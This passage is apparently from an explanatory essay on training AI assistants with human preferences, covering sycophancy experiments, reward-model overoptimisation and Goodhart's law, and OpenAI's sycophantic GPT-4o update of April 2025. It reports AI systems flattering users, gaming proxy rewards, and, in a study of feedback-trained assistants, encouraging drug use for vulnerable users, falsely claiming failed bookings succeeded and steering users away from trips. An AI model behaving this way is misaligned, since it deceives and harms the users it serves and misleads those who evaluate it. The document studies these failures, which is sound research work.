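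One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum's users had decided that the writer was at fault. The AI models tested sided with the writer 51% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate may not apply to current assistants.

The effects on people are more relevant to the fifth claim. In two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of these posts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and told the other to treat them as the opposite.

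| Change with the flattering replies | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% to +15% | +9% |
| Belief in being in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Those with imagined quarrels wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had, but the flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

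A preference model trained on those quality ratings would learn to score flattery higher. Whether it would also learn to favor harmful answers depends on what counts as harm. The researchers had the forum's verdict on the imagined quarrels, so participants who became more confident that they were right were probably mistaken. They had no verdict on the real quarrels. The critical chatbot disapproved of everyone, including participants who had behaved well, and some of those participants may have been better off not apologizing. The live experiment is good evidence that flattery changes what people intend to do, but weaker evidence that the change is for the worse.

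The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of flattery. The study had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so part of each difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves. A blunt chatbot that always finds fault is also easy to beat on quality ratings. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check whether participants later made up with the other person.

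### Why honest judges favour the wrong features

Judges can prefer an answer for its length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the user, regardless of its quality. Wen and colleagues summarise earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023), sycophantic (Sharma and colleagues) or wordy (Kabir and colleagues). Singhal and colleagues, also in 2023, trained a model on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes, and its answers became longer and worse. Formatting sways judges often enough that LMArena corrects its rankings for it.

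A judge can favour length, headings, confidence and agreement with their own views while trying hard to pick the better answer. A long answer is more likely to include the fact that the reader needs, and headings make that fact easier to find. People who know a subject usually hesitate less than people who are guessing. A judge who is right about most things should expect most correct answers to agree with them.

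Suppose 80% of confident answers and 60% of hesitant ones are correct, and a judge has no time to check either. When the judge compares one of each and only one is correct, it is the confident one 73% of the time. Choosing the confident answer is therefore sensible, and instructions to prefer accuracy would only encourage that choice. But a preference model trained on these choices learns to reward confidence, even though a wrong answer can be written as confidently as a right one.

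Agreement is the least reliable of these signs when people ask for advice, because they tend to ask about things they may have got wrong. The soup seller believes in her plan, so the praise fits what she knows, while the candid reply has to convince her that she has missed something.

Planorama's data show that the features people prefer also depend on the task. Balepur and colleagues tried to predict preferences from five simple properties of a plan, including its number of steps, the length of each step and how many words it shared with the question. People usually prefer longer answers, but these users preferred plans with fewer steps, perhaps because they were about to do the work themselves. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. The machine judges did too, but they preferred trivia plans with more steps.

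These properties explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% of the variation in the machines' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in how much a plan helped users. Some of that difference is due to noise in the measure of helpfulness, since nothing can predict a noisy measurement well. In trivia, however, plans with fewer and shorter steps did help users more.

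### The case for going by preferences

People's choices contain information that a test of success leaves out. Planorama's measure counts accuracy and speed, so a plan that taught someone how averages work but took an extra minute would count as less helpful. A traveller might prefer a slower route because it is pretty, and it would be odd to say the motorway helps them more. If annotators choose the clearer or kinder of two correct answers, their choice is evidence that users value clarity or kindness.

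This argument doesn't justify the choices in Planorama, because users had said which plan they expected to make them faster and more accurate, and their expectation was hardly better than a guess. The argument is stronger for the larger CodeLlama. Someone who finishes sooner but is irritated by irrelevant suggestions has a reason to give the model a low rating, and a company that measured only completion time wouldn't know about the irritation.

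A second argument is that many requests, such as one for a retirement poem, have no result that anyone can check. Balepur and colleagues accept that their method suits questions with known answers and that writing is harder to measure. Even with known answers, the study cost about $4,000, and some of the users worked for course credit. They suggest measuring results only for selected cases, or asking experts to judge, such as teachers when the aim is learning. The agent's results on trivia suggest that a machine can sometimes test a plan by carrying it out, although it will miss mistakes that only people make.

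The remaining objection is that a company shouldn't overrule its users about what is good for them. Balepur and colleagues raise this objection, warning that training only for helpfulness could have a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect. An adult may ask for encouragement and want nothing else. If the assistant lectures her about profit margins because a team has decided that staying solvent matters more for customers, it replaces her aims with the team's. Relying on preferences at least leaves the decision to the people affected by the answer, or to annotators who stand in for them.

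The objection has less force when users and researchers agree on the aim. Planorama's users wanted correct answers quickly, with $50 bonuses for the best of them, so giving them the plan that worked better would have served their own goal. The soup seller wants her business to survive, so telling her about the lost pound serves her aim too, even though she asked for something else.

It is harder to judge which answers help people in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues treat a greater willingness to apologise as the better outcome, but the participants in the live chat hadn't said that they wanted to make peace. Some may have needed to hear that they had done nothing wrong. A developer who trained an assistant to make users as willing as possible to apologise would be imposing a view about how people should behave, and would have no more reason to claim to be helping them than a developer who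 trained it on their ratings. Asking participants a month later whether they were glad of the advice would be less intrusive, because they would still be the judges, and by then they would know how the quarrel had turned out.

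## What happens when the score is optimised hard

A preference model can judge ordinary answers well and still be wrong about the ones it scores highest. Suppose an assistant writes many replies to the soup seller, and one in a hundred invents a government grant that would cover her losses. The preference model ranks all the other replies correctly but scores the ones with the invented grant above them. On random pairs of these replies it picks the better one 98% of the time, an excellent test result. But if the team uses best-of-N, she gets the invented grant whenever at least one of the N replies contains it. That happens 15% of the time when N is 16, 47% when N is 64 and 95% when N is 300.

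The fourth claim, that raising the score makes real people prefer the product, can therefore hold for small increases but not large ones. Searching for high scores also finds answers that the preference model overrates, and it finds more of them as the team generates more answers or trains for longer.

### Why high scores mislead

Every score contains some error, and the highest scores tend to have the luckiest errors. A school that awards a prize for the top mark in a single exam has the same problem, since the winner is probably a good pupil who also had a good day. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case, in which errors are unrelated to quality and both follow a bell curve:

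real share of a lead in score = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary by the same amount, only half of an answer's lead in score reflects better quality, on average. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, but by less than the difference in score.

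Rare but very large errors, like the invented grant, can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure further depends on how common such errors are. In some cases it is useless, but when very large errors are common enough, it can make the real result worse.

Scores are also misleading for answers unlike the ones annotators judged. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. A preference model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and then give its top score to an answer too long for anyone to finish reading. Nothing in the training data would contradict that score, because the annotators never saw an answer that long.

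Length can be misleading even when answers aren't unusually long because, like confidence and flattery, it can earn approval without making an answer better. An assistant can add any of these features without improving quality, for example by writing longer answers that contain no more information.

Researchers usually discuss these problems under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 version, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants. The regressional variant covers lucky errors, and the extremal variant covers answers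 outside the familiar range. In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal, as with length and information. In the adversarial variant, somebody games the measure on purpose.

A team can discount high scores to allow for errors that happen to favour an answer. *Embedded Agency* argues that unfamiliar answers are harder to prepare for, because the system's behaviour may change sharply and with little warning as optimisation increases.

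### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, because every version of the assistant needs its own. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the judges with a preference model, treating the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

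They then used each small model's score to choose answers by best-of-N or to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, and tracked that score alongside the true score. Both rose at first, but the true score later levelled off and fell while the small model's score kept rising.

For best-of-N, this formula fitted the true score:

true score = d(a − bd)

The score starts at zero, a is how fast it rises at first, and b is how quickly the improvement wears off. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the assistant's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, that divergence depends only on N:

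KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here is an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| N | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, when N is about 147, and by d = 4 the gain is gone. A team that generates 16 answers gets 90% of the available improvement, so with these numbers best-of-N would require a lot of computation long before it became harmful. Gao and colleagues devised the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still predicted well at 60,000.

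Reinforcement learning can take an assistant much further from where it started, because each step builds on the last. Its results fitted the formula d(a − b log d). It needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the answers, and also far more to spoil them, so knowing what divergence is safe for one method is little help in judging the other. The methods looked more alike when compared at the same small-model score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher true score before declining.

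Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to answers unlike the training data. Random errors in the score alone would slow the rise in quality but wouldn't reverse it.

With larger reward models, b was smaller and the true score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger assistant started out better and so gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

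The experiment's main weakness is that it treats the stand-in judge as right by definition. If the judge gave high scores to answers with invented grants, an assistant that invented them would count as improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which includes the mistakes annotators share.

### How much optimisation the data can support

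In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-N experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the smaller reward models trained on its labels had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that each smaller model reached.

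They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With p at 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so raising K above 7.6 doesn't raise the limit on the gain, which is 3.9σ. A million comparisons would raise the limit to 4.5σ, so ten times the data allows about 14% more improvement.

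In the experiment, the peak closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model, so the exact curve is uncertain, but returns diminish fast under either. A team that doubles the KL divergence it allows would need roughly the square of its previous number of comparisons to justify the increase.

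### Training without a separate preference model

Some developers avoid having a separate score to exploit. Reversing the e^(r/β) formula for idealised training with a KL penalty gives a score that depends only on the assistant:

r = β × log(p_new / p_start) + a constant for the prompt

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this score into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the assistant until preferred answers score higher. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

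All three methods showed over-optimisation, with win rates rising and then falling as the models moved further from their starting point. Under a loose KL penalty, models typically did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better. For two of the methods, including DPO, how well a model's implied scores predicted preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

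Without the preference model, the assistant still learns a proxy score from a limited set of comparisons, and that score can be wrong about answers the comparisons don't cover.

### Language models as the reward

Machine judges have the same problem when developers use them for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained assistants to write stories, using Qwen3 models as judges. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, served as a stand-in for true quality. The researchers trained smaller judges on its choices, used those judges to compare pairs of new stories from an assistant, and then used DPO to train the assistant towards the winners.

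One small judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and agreed with the large judge on about 83% of test pairs. The assistant trained with this judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the large judge, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual scale for such ratings, the peak version would beat the final one about 85% of the time. An untrained version of the small judge agreed with the large judge on only 60% of pairs, yet the assistant trained with it finished higher, at 542.

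Judges that picked the better story without reasoning were less accurate on the test pairs, but the assistants trained with them were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not explain the difference in ratings. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the assistant. With judges that reasoned, the largest assistant peaked sooner than smaller ones, after about 130 steps compared with 320 for the next size down. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of assistant size.

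It is doubtful that the higher-rated stories were better. A different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from training with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, a nearly even split. One of those highly rated assistants opened 94% of its stories with the same line. Someone who read twenty of them would object to the repetition, but the judge saw only two at a time during training, both from the same assistant. Once most of the assistant's stories shared an opening, that opening gave the judge little basis for preferring one story to the other.

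### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users' approval is itself a poor guide to helpfulness. Language models played the users and rated each conversation positively or negatively. The researchers trained the assistant on the most strongly rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated version, and repeated this for several rounds.

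They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

| Conversation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
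| A user asks a political question | Agree, however extreme the user's view |

The assistant, a small Llama model with safety training, behaved almost entirely acceptably at first, except in some advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters also got worse.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. When only 2% of users in the first kind of conversation rewarded encouragement, the assistant still learned to identify them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions made these users easy to identify by implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got the same result with other descriptions.

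If the assistant harms 2% of users and treats the rest well, average scores would hardly change, because about 98% of a random sample of conversations will look fine. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the assistant before and after this training. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

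The study used no real users, and the researchers say the ratings were unrealistic in the conversations about trying something harmful. The results still matter for products that learn from rare signals. If 2% of users press thumbs-up ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 17% of all thumbs-up ratings.

Gao and colleagues had expected their 2022 models to be too weak to show the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The behaviour in this study resembles that variant, but it can be explained without a plan to deceive, because training reinforced whatever earned approval, including deception.

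### Limiting how far the assistant moves

A KL penalty helps mainly by making unfamiliar answers rarer. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the true score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty ended the improvement sooner, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

A strong penalty can also prevent useful improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's strength over a short run, the peak rating was 1,122 with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest. No single setting is right for every team, and a team can find a good one only by measuring quality separately from the score.

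Early stopping depends on the same separate measurement. In the story-writing run that fell from 803 to 501, keeping the version from the peak would have avoided the 302-point drop. But a team that tests 47 versions and keeps the best is choosing partly on luck, so it should test the winner again with new judgements.

Neither remedy does much about features that raise approval without improving the answers. An assistant can become slightly more flattering without moving far from where it started. The KL divergence is also an average over prompts, so if training changes the answers to 2% of users by a KL divergence of 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is only 0.2.

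### Using several preference models

The errors that inflate an answer's score differ from one preference model to another, so a team can train several models and combine their scores. If quality and error vary equally, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the share of an answer's lead that comes from better quality from a half to four fifths. A more cautious team can use the lowest of the four scores, so that an answer needs a high score from every model.

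Aouad and colleagues cite two tests of groups of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that the groups help to reduce over-optimisation.

Preference models used as a group never make fully independent errors, because they usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from similar language models. When they disagree about an unfamiliar answer, the disagreement can warn developers that the score is unreliable. But if every annotator liked flattery, all the models will score flattery highly, and their agreement will make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

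### Collecting fresh judgements

New judgements of the assistant's latest answers turn unfamiliar answers into familiar ones. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a team covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the true score rises by

b × d × log k

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, the true score is 2.6 after one round, 3.3 after two and 4.0 after four. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.7, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same, and it leaves the loss from lucky errors unchanged.

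Wolf and colleagues found that retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

New feedback can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, and the assistant's behaviour became more extreme because the feedback rewarded it again.

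### Removing or limiting a misleading feature

When a team knows which feature is misleading, it can correct for it directly. A length correction, for example, requires the assistant to earn more approval for each extra word. Rafailov and colleagues tried one with DPO. It produced better summaries for their length, but quality still rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point, and the correction may have made the fall worse. When the model stayed close to its starting point, the corrected version did worse than the ordinary one. A length correction also leaves in place all the other features that earn approval without improving quality, such as the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned to use.

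A team can also replace a weighted sum with a constraint. Suppose the reward is helpfulness plus 0.3 times charm. An answer that gains 4 points of charm can lose a point of helpfulness and still come out 0.2 ahead. Under a constraint, the team raises charm only as long as helpfulness stays above a fixed level, so extra charm can't make up for helpfulness below that level. This limits the damage from optimising charm, but it relies on the helpfulness score, which also overrates some answers by chance and has blind spots.

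Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations before training. In one version, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation rated above 2, however pleased the user was. Screening often reduced the harmful behaviour. It worked better than mixing in ordinary safety data, which had little effect even when it made up 75% of the training examples. The safety data improved the assistant's results on the standard tests, so a team that relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

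In the booking conversations, screening stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to catch this, and a customer would have found it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

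## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trained the model and why it went ahead with the release. Users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so OpenAI checked the model against much the same proxy for helpfulness that it had used in training.

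According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an example of its flattery in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea "has potential".

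### How the rewards changed

OpenAI usually updates GPT-4o by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them in one model. OpenAI intended the April changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned ratings into a reward, but it probably used a learned model to predict them, as Meta did with heart reactions.

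OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose flattery lowers an answer's total reward by 0.7 points, and each of three changes reduces that penalty by 0.3. A team that tests the changes one at a time will find that flattery still lowers the reward by 0.4 points, so training still discourages it. But all three changes together make flattery raise the reward by 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

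The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It blames the combination of changes, not the thumbs ratings alone, and says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All three explanations involve users' approval, but none gives the weights or the size of the effect.

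### The decision to release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
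| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no check that specifically measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test couldn't independently check the model because it measured approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model on. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of flattering answers and 3% of candid ones, and training raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60%. The A/B test will show 24% more thumbs-up, even if no answer has become more accurate. Meta's P[Love] would have the same weakness if it were used to check a model trained to earn hearts.

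Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. OpenAI's account doesn't list return visits among the training rewards, so they were a more independent measure than thumbs ratings. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can make people more willing to come back.

OpenAI trusted these numbers over a few experts' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison, in a 2025 post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the company's biggest mistake. The decision was easier to defend at the time. "Slightly off" doesn't identify a fault, and OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. A company could release very little if it cancelled every release whose tone a tester disliked.

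Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. Three employees told them that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault before the release. Either way, OpenAI could have delayed the release, asked the testers for examples, and counted how often the old and new versions praised bad ideas.

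OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, as a quick partial fix. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

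### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check models more thoroughly against the Model Spec. It said it would announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

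OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model on 7 August, included a measure of sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

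These are large falls, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same kind of judge graded the training answers and the test answers, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever that judge labels as flattery. The A/B figures come from real conversations, so they don't depend on a fixed set of prompts, but they could still leave out flattery that the judge fails to detect.

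Anthropic has reported a similar improvement. The Claude 4.5 models it released in autumn 2025 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment that relies on the company's own announcements. The two companies used different tests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI's later reports have put more emphasis on related problems. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) has no sycophancy score but includes tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The contents page of *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) lists no section on sycophancy. In that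 report's test of emotional reliance, 96.3% of the model's messages followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 99.5% for the previous model, a drop that OpenAI says was not statistically significant. Flattery may encourage dependence, but it can also occur without it, as when a chatbot praises a bad business plan.

OpenAI has also begun to publish results on how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. It reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. This partly keeps its promise, but the Spec covers much besides flattery, so a model's overall score could rise even if it flattered people more.

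Independent evidence on recent models is limited and mixed. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026), a table of benchmark results from April 2026, lists a sycophancy rate of 53 for GPT-5.2, compared with 34 for GPT-4o. This is the opposite of the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5. But ChatGPT had its own version of GPT-4o, so the score of 34 may not apply to the model that flattered people in 2025, and the benchmark may test a different kind of agreement.

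For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT they wanted to leave a secure job to build an app, despite having no funding, plan or technical skills. It replied "I wouldn't quit yet" and suggested testing demand and working out how long the money would last. But when the journalist asked it to guess their intelligence from a short conversation, it guessed "clearly above average" and argued the case at length. The article covers only five such tests, too few to show how common either response is.

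### What A/B tests select for

A/B tests can make a language model more flattering even if no reward model favours flattery. Almost any change to a model can accidentally affect its tone. A company that releases only the versions that bring more people back will keep the accidental changes that increase return visits, which can include flattery.

Suppose a team tests four candidates for each update and picks the one users return to most. If agreeableness varies by chance among the candidates and users always return most to the most agreeable one, the team's pick will be, on average, about one standard deviation more agreeable than a typical candidate. If each new set of candidates starts from the last pick, five updates will add about five standard deviations. Real selection would be weaker, because people return for many other reasons. Choosing among candidates a few times a year also gives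 a company much less control over a model's behaviour than training does.

The commercial pressure continued after April. Users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer within weeks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI watches whether people return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", which is often true, although people also came back to the April update.

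Giving up live tests would not solve the problem, since OpenAI's offline tests missed the flattery too. According to the GPT-5.1 addendum, live measurements show how often a problem occurs in real use and capture changes in users' behaviour, while OpenAI's offline tests use difficult, typically very long conversations that are closer to the worst case. An A/B test that counts users' approval can favour flattery, but a team can also use A/B tests to detect it. For GPT-5, OpenAI took a random sample of answers from its early A/B tests and measured how many were sycophantic.

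Live tests are much better at detecting common faults than rare ones. If an update raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 15%, a team would need about 700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it raised the rate of a harmful response from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2 in 10,000, the team would need about 235,000 from each. The GPT-5.1 addendum warns that its live measurements of such responses have wide margins of error.

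This problem affects how much weight to give the live results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update to ChatGPT on 6 August. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in live tests, released the model, and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the worse result doesn't necessarily mean more people would be harmed. But these bad responses are so rare that a live test can easily miss an increase. In May 2025 OpenAI had said it would block launches on other evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", but it didn't say how bad that evidence would have to be.

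### Checks before trusting a score

Before relying on a higher score, a team should test the model with a measure that wasn't used in its training. To check for flattery, the team can ask the same question from opposite sides. TechRadar's journalist told ChatGPT in one chat that social media had made people happier, and in another that it had made them lonelier. The first reply began "I agree with part of that" and the second "Broadly, yes". A team could submit the soup plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and check that the assistant mentions the lost pound both times. If the team later trains on this test, it will need a new one. OpenAI wrote some of the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after training had finished, so the model couldn't have trained on them.

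Delayed outcomes can show whether people still value an answer once they have acted on it. The soup seller might give the praise a thumbs-up in March and regret it by June, when she has sold 5,000 bowls and lost £5,000. A company that updates its model every few months can't wait that long before each release, but it can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version, ask both groups later how the advice worked out, and reverse the update if the group on the new version did worse. Counting only how many people return would have made the April update look like a success.

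Expert testers should be able to stop a release until somebody has tested their objection. In April, a failed safety test could block the model, but the testers who noticed its tone could only advise. A team could ask these testers to describe the fault and supply examples, then measure how common it is in the old and new versions. For a fault as common as flattery, this might take a few days, a short delay for a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. Measuring the fault also helps avoid blocking an update just because a tester dislikes a friendly tone.

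The team should also look for changes that testers haven't noticed by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing their answers. At Meta, a count of common words could have exposed the chatbot's extra goodbyes. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, and milder flags also became less common overall. The totals alone would have hidden an increase in flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tried to predict how often the model would break its content policies in real use, and warned that usage changes over time and is hard to reproduce in a test.

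If the new version's answers score higher and also contain more praise, the team can compare old and new answers that contain about the same amount of praise. If the new answers no longer score higher, the original difference probably came from the praise.
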